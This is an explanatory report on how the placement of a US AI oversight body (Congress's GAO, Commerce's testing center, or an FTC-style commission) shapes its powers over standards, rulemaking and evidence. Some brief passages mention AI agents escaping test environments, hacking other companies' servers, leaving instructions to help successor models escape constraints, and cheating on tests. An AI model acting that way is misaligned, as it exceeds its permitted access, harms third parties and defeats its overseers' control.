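# How the Branch of Government That Houses an AI Oversight Body Shapes What It Can Do

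## What are the possible homes for an AI oversight body?

An AI oversight body is a public office whose staff examine artificial intelligence systems or the companies that build them. They might test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, develop ways to measure a model's reliability, or investigate accidents. The United States government could put such an office in several places. The choice matters because the Constitution divides federal power among three branches, and an office can use only the kind of power its branch holds.

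This report covers United States federal law. State legislators are also active on AI, and those in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. But state offices answer to governors and state legislatures, and the federal law on the president's power to dismiss officials does not apply to them.

### Three branches and three placements

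Congress makes the laws, decides how much money each part of the government may spend, and investigates the rest of the government. The president heads the executive branch, which carries out the laws through departments such as Commerce and Energy and through many smaller agencies. The courts settle disputes about what the laws mean and whether somebody has broken them. Because judges wait for a case to reach them, the courts are a poor home for an office that has to look for problems itself. They matter to AI oversight mainly when a company fights a subpoena or challenges a rule.

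Fining a developer or writing a rule for the whole industry is executive work, because it carries out a law that Congress passed. In the Supreme Court's current view, the people who do that work must answer to the president. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in June 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission "unquestionably exercises executive power" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). Congress may still create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", he wrote (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). Those functions are legislating, controlling federal money and overseeing the executive. An office that works for Congress can therefore study, audit and advise with considerable freedom, but it cannot regulate or punish companies.

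An AI oversight body can work for Congress, sit inside an executive department, or be a commission that Congress tries to keep independent of the president. These three placements do not match the three branches of government one for one.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and is the largest of its support agencies. Congress formed it in 1921 to investigate all matters related to the use of public funds, according to GAO's *About*. About 95% of its work begins with a question from Congress, GAO (2025) reports. Roughly half of that work comes from study requirements that Congress writes into laws, and the other half from requests by committee leaders. More than 600 new ones arrive in a typical year. Staff audit spending, evaluate programs, assess technologies and testify at hearings about 60 times a year. Their subjects range from weapons development to the government's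 own use of AI. Congress does not dictate GAO's methods or answers.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) issues reports, often with recommendations that no one is legally required to follow. GAO says its reach extends "to wherever the federal dollar goes". That includes much of government but suits AI poorly, since private money pays for most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones).

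Congress and the president both help choose the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Government Accountability Office*, when the post is vacant, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three people. The president may ask for more names, then appoints someone with the Senate's consent. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO*, and so normally outlasts the president who made the appointment and does not need to win reappointment.

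The executive branch's closest equivalent to an AI oversight body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, which is part of the Commerce Department. CAISSI's name follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, in which President Donald Trump told the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page.

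CAISSI's staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Their duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also include checking foreign models for backdoors, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and working out evaluation methods with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. No one in government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the testers, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* centers on this weakness.

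The center's leaders answer to the Commerce secretary, who answers to the president, so the White House can bring the center's testers closer if it wants to. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

The model for the third placement is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as Congress designed it in 1914. By the FTC's own account, its staff investigate single companies or whole industries, sue companies that break the law, write consumer protection rules and collect complaints from the public. Its main statute lets it investigate and prevent unfair competition and ["unfair or deceptive acts or practices"]. That wording could plausibly cover a developer that lied to customers about its safety tests, although Congress wrote it without AI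 in mind.

The distance from the president came from the rules on membership. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, the president appoints five commissioners to seven-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The first five had terms of three, four, five, six and seven years so that their seats would not all open at once. Anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the remainder of the term, which keeps the terms staggered. If every commissioner served a full term and no longer, a president would fill between two and four of the five seats in four years.

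Finally, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), whose official summary describes the FTC as "an independent, non-partisan body of experts". The Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026), so the FTC is now a better example of the commission Congress wanted than of one it can still create.

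### Created by statute or by executive decision

Two offices in the same building can have very different legal bases. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress have passed and the president has signed, or that Congress has passed again over a veto. Ending an office created by statute normally takes another statute, which requires winning votes in both houses.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote, and the next president can revoke it with a signature, as Trump did on the first day of his second term with Biden's main AI order. A department's secretary can also set up a unit using the general authority to organize the department, and a later secretary can rename it, give it a different job or close it.

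CAISI is an office of this weaker kind. The Commerce Department launched it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and later officials changed its name and mission without asking Congress. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the office for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but a year of funding does not oblige anyone to keep it.

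The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would close that gap by establishing the center in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, with an authorization of $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. An authorization permits spending, but Congress must still provide the money through annual appropriations bills. An office created by law can therefore still lose its funding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its own scientific advisory agency, by statute in 1972 and shut it in 1995 by withdrawing its funds.

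The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a useful comparison for any AI body that might work for Congress. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020) describes how its staff of about 140 wrote long studies of new technologies, which took 18 months on average, under a board of legislators from both parties and both houses. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for Congress what bills would cost, is another useful comparison. So is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and is often what people have in mind when they want an investigator for AI accidents.

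| Body | Branch | Legal basis | Who appoints the head | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Legislative | Statute, 1921 | President, with Senate consent, after a congressional commission recommends names | Audits and reports with recommendations |
| CBO | Legislative | Statute, 1974 | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Cost estimates and budget forecasts |
| OTA (closed 1995) | Legislative | Statute, 1972 | Its board of legislators | Technology assessments |
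| CAISSI | Executive, inside Commerce | Executive decision, 2023 | Executive officials; no statute sets a procedure | Model evaluations and voluntary guidelines |
| FTC | Executive, with the design of an independent commission | Statute, 1914 | President picks the chair from commissioners whom the Senate has confirmed | Investigations, lawsuits and rules |
| NTSB | Executive, with the design of an independent board | Statute, 1974 | President, with Senate consent | Accident reports and safety recommendations |

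### Four properties and three tasks

Four properties determine most of what an oversight body can do, and its staff will notice the power to obtain evidence soonest. When a company refuses a request, staff with only a voluntary agreement can ask again, while staff with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, can take the refusal to court. Evidence about AI also goes beyond paperwork, since testers may need to use a model before its release, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, and investigators may need the logs of what it did.

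Protection from dismissal matters when the staff reach an unwelcome finding. Suppose testers conclude that a model from a company in favor with the White House gives real help to someone making a pathogen. A director whom the president can fire at will may still report this, but will know that doing so could end in dismissal. Congress can try to reduce that risk with removal protection, or with a long single term like the Comptroller General's.

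The FTC can issue rules that have the force of law, and a company that breaks one can face penalties. GAO makes recommendations and CAISI offers guidelines, neither of which is binding.

Continuity is whether the office still exists after an election, with the same job and enough money and staff to do it. It is harder to judge than the other three. The AI Safety Institute survived the change from Biden to Trump, as MeriTalk notes, but with a different name and mission statement. Whether that counts as continuity depends on whether one cares more about the institute's survival or its mission.

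No placement gives an office all four. Rulemaking is executive power, so an office that makes rules has to accept the president's control. An office that works for Congress avoids much of that control but cannot make rules. How much the lack of rulemaking power matters depends on the office's task, and an AI oversight body might have any of three tasks.

One task of an oversight body is testing AI models. In 2026 a center in the Commerce Department assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on June 16. Anyone could download the model, so the testers didn't need permission. To check a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, testers must get access from the developer, because no one else has the model yet.

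Incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into another company's servers during a routine job, investigators would want the agent's logs and instructions, and the developer's internal messages about earlier warnings, before anyone deleted them. They would also have to be free to conclude that a government tester had missed the problem.

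Setting standards means agreeing on how to measure or build something, which is different from testing it. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which tests cars by crashing them with dummies inside, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. An AI standard might specify how evaluators should check whether an agent cheated on a test, for instance by looking up the answers, so that scores from two laboratories can be compared. Carmakers have to meet the highway agency's standards, but AI developers can ignore CAISSI's unless a law or a rule makes them binding.

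## Who can write AI standards, and who can make them binding?

Anyone can write an AI standard. A university laboratory, a trade association or GAO could publish a method for testing whether a model helps people make weapons, and developers might adopt it because it is good. Forcing them to adopt it takes a statute or a rule from an agency authorized by statute to issue one. Under a line of Supreme Court decisions, an agency that Congress controls cannot issue that rule.

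### Why Congress's own agencies cannot regulate

Between 1976 and 1991, the Supreme Court struck down four arrangements in which Congress passed a law and then kept some control over how others carried it out.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Election Commission could not make or enforce rules because of who chose its members. Congress had recently set up the commission to police campaign money, with power to write rules and sue violators. Congressional leaders picked four of its six voting members and the president picked two, and both houses had to confirm all six. The Court ruled that anyone with significant authority under federal law is an officer of the United States. The Constitution lets the president appoint officers and, for lower-ranking ones, lets Congress give the choice to the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments, but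 not to congressional leaders. The commissioners could still gather and publish information, as a congressional committee can. Congress rebuilt the commission that year with six presidential appointees.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision of immigration law that let either house of Congress cancel the attorney general's suspension of a deportation. Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, won a suspension, and the House canceled it in 1975. The Court held that the House's vote was legislation because it changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, and legislation has to pass both houses and go to the president. By the same reasoning, Congress could not let one of its committees overturn a Commerce Department decision to clear an AI model for release.

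The closest precedent for an AI regulator inside Congress is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A 1985 law set yearly ceilings for the federal deficit. If the forecast deficit exceeded the ceiling, the directors of the Congressional Budget Office and the White House budget office calculated cuts for each program. The Comptroller General reviewed their figures and reported his own, and the president had to order the cuts he specified. But Congress could remove the Comptroller General for causes as broad as "inefficiency", and the Court reasoned that an official obeys whoever can remove him, even if they never use that power. Because Congress may not execute the laws, the Court concluded that it cannot give that job to an official it controls.

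The law's defenders replied that the Comptroller General's task was mechanical. The Court disagreed, because he had to interpret the statute and judge the facts that determined how it applied. I expect that reasoning to apply to much AI oversight work that looks purely technical.

If a statute required developers of frontier models to run suitable safety tests, whoever decided which models counted as frontier models and which tests were suitable would be executing the statute.

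Congress also tried working through an outside body. It agreed to hand Washington's two federal airports to a regional authority, on condition that the authority set up a review board of nine members of Congress. The board could veto the authority's budget, bonds, regulations, master plan and choice of chief executive. The authority's lawyers argued that state law had created the board and that its members served as individuals. In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority concluded that the board was an agent of Congress, because Congress had demanded it and members of Congress sat on it. The majority did not have to decide whether the veto was an executive or a legislative power, because it was unconstitutional either way. An agent of Congress cannot hold executive power, and an exercise of legislative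 power has to go through both houses and the president.

Congress amended the airports law within six months. The board lost its veto but could still make recommendations, and if the authority's directors rejected one, their decision had to wait 60 legislative days for Congress to review it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down this version too in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994). Board members could let a decision take effect at once or delay it, and the judges thought this choice gave them real leverage over the directors. A congressional office that could choose which AI models to hold back for two months would probably be struck down for the same reason, even if it otherwise only gave advice.

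Courts have, however, accepted waiting periods that apply to every decision. President George H. W. Bush suggested one in his *Statement of Administration Policy* on the 1991 airports bill. The authority would report its plans, wait 60 days and go ahead unless Congress passed a joint resolution, which has to go to the president like any bill.

### What Congress's agencies can do instead

GAO's staff could publish a complete test for biological risk, including a scoring method, and recommend that Commerce adopt it. They could also testify at a hearing about which developers had run the test. None of this requires executive power, and a public list of companies that skipped the test might lead some of them to run it.

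GAO does have one power to delay, which applies to federal contracts. When a losing bidder protests, the award pauses while GAO investigates. The D.C. Circuit has noted that two other appeals courts upheld this pause. But the contracting agency can override it in urgent cases, and GAO's investigation ends only in a recommendation. In a footnote to *Bowsher*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed stronger enforcement duties that Congress had given the Comptroller General, including imposing civil penalties under a 1975 energy law. The Court did not rule on those duties, but its reasoning makes it unlikely that GAO could lawfully fine AI developers.

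Congress can also tie a vote to a fact that its agency reports. The 1985 deficit law had a fallback of this kind, which the Court allowed to take effect. The budget directors sent their figures to a joint committee, which had five days to report them to both houses in a resolution. Members could not amend the resolution, and the cuts became binding if both houses passed it and the president signed it. For AI, a congressional office might certify that models had crossed a danger threshold, which would trigger a quick vote on whether to require a test.

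Something similar already happens under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which gives Congress a fast way to overturn agency rules. In December 2017 GAO's lawyers concluded that a 2013 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans counted as a rule. That made the bulletin eligible for a fast-track vote, and Congress overturned it in May 2018. GAO's opinion was not binding, but without it the vote would have been much harder to get.

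### How an executive agency makes a rule

Before an agency can write a rule, Congress has to pass a statute that gives it power over the subject and some principle to guide its use of that power. The Supreme Court has been lenient about how precise the principle must be. In 2001 it upheld a law that told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level needed to protect public health. That leniency may not last, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately about delegated power in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

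No statute directs Commerce to require safety tests of frontier models. The department came closest to regulating them in September 2024, when its export-control bureau proposed making developers report on their most powerful models. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and on Biden's main AI executive order, which Trump revoked before Commerce finished the rule.

If a statute allows it, officials draft the rule and send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews significant rules. OIRA normally has up to 90 days for its review under an order President Clinton signed in 1993. Its staff compare the rule's costs with its benefits, circulate the draft to other departments and can send it back. If the president's advisers object to a draft, it may never be published.

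The agency then publishes the draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and anyone may comment. Officials must consider the comments, and the final rule goes through OIRA again before it is published. They must answer the significant comments when they publish the rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. An agency can skip the comments for good cause, such as an emergency, but judges read that exception narrowly.

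Public comment is awkward for a biological-risk test. If Commerce published the questions, developers could train their models on the answers, and some questions might help an attacker. Officials would probably publish the method and keep the questions secret. A developer could then argue in court that it never had a fair chance to comment on the questions.

Once the rule is final, companies can sue. Judges ask whether the agency explained its choices reasonably and whether the statute allowed them. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, which made it harder for agencies to show that a statute allows their choices.

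Suppose a law covers models "capable of catastrophic harm" and leaves the phrase undefined. A developer could now persuade a judge that its model falls outside the phrase, even if Commerce's scientists disagree. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can avoid this by expressly letting the secretary define the covered models. Judges then check only that the definition stays within the limits Congress set and that the reasoning is sound. They would read the rulemaking powers in the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill, in the same way.

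Finally, Congress can repeal the rule under the Congressional Review Act. Repeal takes a simple majority in each house, rather than the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, but the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The agency then cannot issue a rule that is substantially the same unless a new law permits it. Congress used this power once before 2017 and 16 times in 2017 and 2018, mostly against rules from the end of the Obama administration. A testing rule issued in a president's last months would be similarly vulnerable to repeal.

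This process is slow. GAO examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen.

### Commissions lose their separate route

Until 2025 a commission could write rules without sending them to OIRA. Trump's order of February 18, 2025, "Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies", requires nearly all commissions to submit significant rules to OIRA before publication, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The order also lets the White House budget director review whether their spending is consistent with the president's policies, and binds their staff to the legal views of the president and the attorney general.

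When Trump signed the order requiring independent commissions to submit significant rules for White House review, a commissioner with removal protection might have refused to comply and kept the job. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, most commissioners who refused would probably lose their jobs. An AI commission's testing rule would therefore go through the same White House office as a Commerce Department rule, and the commissioners would also have to vote on it.

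It has also become harder for departments and commissions to impose penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own administrative judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury in federal court, because the charge resembled the fraud claims that courts have long tried and the fine was meant to punish him.

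How far *Jarkesy* reaches into AI depends on the offense. A developer accused of lying about its test results looks a lot like the hedge fund manager, so an agency seeking a fine would have to go to court. A developer that failed to run a required test looks more like an employer that broke a workplace safety rule, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule a 1977 decision that allowed agencies to impose such fines themselves. A cautious drafter would give the agency authority to sue in federal court for both kinds of offense and fund the lawyers to do it.

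### How a voluntary standard becomes a duty

NIST avoids most of this process because its standards do not bind companies. Its scientists publish a draft, hold workshops, collect comments and revise. They spent about 18 months on the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks that companies may use in full, in part or not at all. More than 240 organizations commented, and the framework came out in January 2023.

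Industry engineers tend to speak more openly with an agency that cannot fine them, and NIST's reputation rests on the quality of its measurements. Those are good reasons to have NIST keep writing the technical standards and have another body make them binding.

Government purchasing is the easiest way to make a standard binding. NIST wrote a set of security controls for sensitive information on contractors' computers, and the Defense Department made them a condition of its contracts. A department could likewise refuse to buy AI models that had not passed a particular test, though this would bind only developers that want to sell to it.

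An agency can also write a rule that names the standard, so that violating the standard violates the rule. Federal publishing regulations limit such a rule to the edition the agency approved. When a new edition comes out, the old one stays binding until the agency amends the rule. This delay matters little for steel pipe standards, but an AI test can become useless within months because every leading model passes it.

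Congress solved this problem for toys in 2008, when it made a private organization's voluntary safety standard compulsory. Private engineers keep the standard current, and a revised edition becomes binding after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission decides that the revision does not improve safety.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government write more of the standards itself. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. They would have six months to publish the levels. Making the safeguards compulsory would still take a statute, and probably rules as well.

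### A FINRA for AI

The main rival proposal would put both standards and testing in an industry body. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties.

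In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above set thresholds would count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily share those models up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological and other dangerous abilities. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones. Once the process had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass the tests before being deployed in the United States.

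According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favored a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

Neither has happened. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go ahead with a safety group without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch it by early 2027. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They have not set out any enforcement powers for the group.

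They have also not settled who would do the testing. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the plan, reports that some members of the working group wanted to add tests to those the Commerce Department's center already runs. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry feared the body would become a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

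Gomez's complaint has a long legal history. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided. Private bodies may therefore advise and do much of the work as long as a government agency makes the final decision. The Court applied the same principle in 2025 to the private company that helps run a federal telephone subsidy.

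In 2016, the appeals court in Washington ruled that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, could not help write standards for the freight railroads that compete with it for track, because Amtrak had its own interests at stake. Two years later, the court let Amtrak keep that role after removing an arbitration clause that could have given it the final say. In 2024, the court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

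These problems arise only in Hassabis's compulsory stage, since nobody has to take part in the voluntary one. A private board backed by Google's money would decide which models, including those from Google's rivals, count as frontier and which tests they must pass. To survive in court, the scheme would need a federal agency that could reject or rewrite each of those decisions, and quarterly updates would give the agency a lot to review.

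Federal supervision would also reduce antitrust risk. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the situation became serious enough. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk a lawsuit, and a purely private body would have less protection than one acting under a statute.

### One biological test, four issuers

A rule could require developers to use a specified method to measure how much a frontier model helps untrained people solve virology laboratory problems, and to submit the score before releasing the model.

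GAO could not validly issue the requirement itself. Choosing who must run the test and how is execution of the law, and *Bowsher* bars an office whose head Congress can remove from doing that. GAO could publish the method as a recommendation, and Congress could make it binding on everyone by copying it into a statute. Congress could not, without legal risk, require developers to run whatever test GAO currently recommends, because GAO would then be making the binding choice each time it revised the method.

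The Commerce Department could publish the method now through its AI testing center, and developers with voluntary agreements might well use it. A rule requiring developers to use it would fail because no statute authorizes one. With a clear statute, the rule would succeed if the White House approved it, a judge accepted the agency's explanation, and Congress didn't overturn it. The next administration could repeal the rule, but it would have to repeat notice and comment and give reasons.

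The FTC has the broadest relevant powers of any existing commission, but they are poorly suited to requiring a biological test. They concern consumers, while a pathogen would mostly endanger people who never bought the model. The FTC must also write consumer protection rules through a slower procedure than the ordinary one. Judges would probably want a clearer instruction from Congress before they let the FTC impose the test on the whole industry. Under its existing power over deception, the FTC could act only against a developer that lied about its score. A new AI commission with its own statute could issue the requirement much as Commerce could, with the same White House review.

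The industry's planned authority could adopt the test fastest. Its members could sign contracts requiring them to run the test and publish the scores, and a court might enforce those contracts. But the contracts would not bind a developer that never joined, and a member could leave when the test became inconvenient. A statute could require all developers to follow the authority's test if a federal agency approved the test first.

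Voluntary tests are the easiest to update. A private body or NIST can replace an outdated benchmark within weeks, and engineers are more likely to trust people who build such tests for a living. A binding rule can require testing even of developers that would rather avoid it, but it may take years to write and longer to defend.

A reasonable compromise in the toy law would be for Congress to impose the duty to test in the statute itself, let NIST or a private body revise the method, and have each revision take effect after a short period unless Commerce rejected it. Commerce would need staff with the expertise, and enough access to the developers' own results, to tell within that period whether a new test was worse than the old one.

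## Who can force an AI company to hand over evidence?

A congressional committee or the FTC can force developers to hand over their test results, while CAISSI can only ask for them. GAO can demand nearly any record from a federal agency but very little from a private company, and CBO can demand nothing from a company.

Even when an oversight body has a legal right to evidence, a company can often delay handing it over for a year. By then, the company may have released a successor to the model in question.

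### What a congressional committee can demand

The Constitution doesn't mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court ruled in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress can compel people to provide information it needs to legislate. A Senate committee was investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had not prosecuted the figures in the Teapot Dome oil scandal, and it subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. When Mally did not appear, the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The Court upheld the arrest nearly three years later, reasoning that Congress cannot write good laws without information and needs some way to get it from people who refuse.

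By the same reasoning, a subpoena must have a legislative purpose, meaning that the information could help Congress make a law, set a budget or check how an existing law is working. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), a union organizer had told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past but refused to name people he thought had left the Communist Party. The Court threw out his conviction because the committee had never made clear what it was investigating, so he could not tell whether the questions were relevant. It added that Congress has no power to expose people's affairs for the sake of exposure.

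*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) arose when House committees subpoenaed Donald Trump's accountants and banks for his financial records. The Supreme Court set a stricter test for subpoenas seeking a president's personal papers. An AI company could not invoke that test to protect its own records. The Court also restated the limits that apply to all congressional subpoenas, including that a committee may not use one for law enforcement. The accountants began handing over records in 2022, more than three years after the first subpoena.

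These limits would rarely let an AI developer withhold evidence. A committee considering whether to require pre-release testing has an obvious reason to ask what a developer's own tests found. Its demand would be easier to challenge if its chair said the aim was to punish a company for one accident.

Politics is a bigger obstacle, since the minority party usually cannot issue subpoenas. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI's letter had 23 questions and an August 24 deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. OpenAI had no legal duty to answer.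 Under House rules, only a committee majority, or a chair to whom the committee has delegated the power, can authorize a subpoena, and Republicans held both the majorities and the chairs.

### What happens when a company refuses Congress

A company that objects to a congressional committee's subpoena generally cannot get a judge to cancel it. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that judges may not block a subpoena when the committee is acting within its legislative role. The company can comply, negotiate, or refuse and wait for Congress to act.

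If a company refuses to hand over evidence, Congress can refer the case for prosecution. Willful refusal is a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in jail and, under the contempt statute itself, a fine of $100 to $1,000, according to PolicyRisk. If the committee and then the full chamber vote for contempt, the case goes to the U.S. attorney in Washington. That prosecutor works for the president, so a developer on good terms with the White House may have little to fear. A conviction also would not force the company to hand over the documents. Courts have held that later cooperation does not undo the offense, although Congress can say it no longer wants the case pursued, as Mondaq's *Senate unanimously holds corporate executive in contempt of Congress* explains.

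A civil lawsuit is more useful to a committee that wants documents, because a judge can order the company to produce them and penalize it until it does. A statute has allowed the Senate to bring such lawsuits since 1978. It covers private companies and state officials but not federal officials acting in their official roles, according to PolicyRisk's *Senate actions*.

The Senate's fight with Backpage, a classified-advertising site, is the best guide to how long this takes. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for records of how the site screened advertisements for sex trafficking. He refused on free speech grounds. Although the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to sue, a judge ordered him to comply only in August, and the Supreme Court declined to pause that order in September, eleven months after the subpoena.

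The House has no such statute but maintains that it can sue anyway. Co-Equal's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* counts five such suits in recent years. One was against Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel whom a House committee subpoenaed in April 2019. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the House had suffered the kind of injury that allows a lawsuit. A three-judge panel of the court then dismissed the case because no statute gave the House a right to sue. The full court set the panel's ruling aside, and McGahn testified in June 2021 under a settlement. An AI company could also argue that no statute gives the House a right to sue, and it might win.

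Either chamber can also send its own officers to arrest a witness, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty, but neither has done so since the 1930s. Garvey (2019), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, listed ways to strengthen enforcement against executive officials, including faster court hearings and a separate office to prosecute contempt. Faster hearings would also strengthen enforcement against companies.

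Congress has seldom used criminal contempt or civil suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities*. Much of a committee's strength comes from its influence over legislation, because a developer that wants a favorable federal law, or wants to avoid a bad one, has reason to keep the committee's chair happy.

### GAO's long reach into agencies

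Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, every federal agency must give the Comptroller General whatever information the office requires about the agency's duties, activities and finances. If an agency is slow, the Comptroller General can send its head a written request, and the head has 20 days to explain any refusal. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to Congress and the president, wait another 20 days, and sue.

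GAO may not sue for records about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the White House budget director can also block a lawsuit by certifying that the records contain internal deliberations or law enforcement material and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. They must sign the certification personally and give reasons.

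A developer's test results probably become agency records once CAISI has a copy, so a committee chair who didn't want a public fight with the company could ask GAO to get them from Commerce.

GAO's right to sue has had one serious test, which GAO lost. In 2001 two House Democrats asked GAO to find out whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met with. Cheney's office supplied some cost records but no names. GAO dropped its request for minutes and notes, filed its formal report that August, and sued in February 2002, the first such suit by a Comptroller General.

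In December 2002, Judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. Plaintiffs in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury themselves, and Bates concluded that the Comptroller General had not, either personally or as Congress's agent. He stressed that neither chamber of Congress nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorized the suit.

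GAO disagreed with the ruling but did not appeal. GAO (2003) pointed out that, before it sued, two Senate committee chairs and two subcommittee chairs had asked it to pursue the investigation. It also complained that the ruling left private citizens with more power to get executive records than the Comptroller General. It said that agencies still had to provide information and that it could sue again on different facts. The Congressional Research Service was more worried, and thought in its report *Walker v. Cheney* that the decision could significantly limit GAO's leverage.

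Congress responded in 2017 by authorizing the Comptroller General to sue for agency records and directing courts to recognize that authorization. This answers part of Bates's reasoning, since GAO can now point to a recent and explicit instruction from Congress. The change may not answer the rest, because the injury requirement comes from the Constitution and Congress cannot waive it. GAO would be safest if a full chamber voted for the particular lawsuit.

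Cheney's lawyers made other arguments that Bates did not rule on. They said that suing to enforce a law is executive work, which Congress cannot give to its own agent. They also said that GAO may evaluate only programs carried out under a statute, and that the president had created the task force under his own constitutional powers. A future president could make this second argument about AI testers who worked in the White House. It would be harder to make about CAISI, which sits in an agency that Congress created and spends money that Congress provided.

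### GAO's short reach into companies

GAO can subpoena a private company, but only for records that another law or an agreement with the company already entitles GAO to see. For most AI developers, the most likely source of that right is a federal contract.

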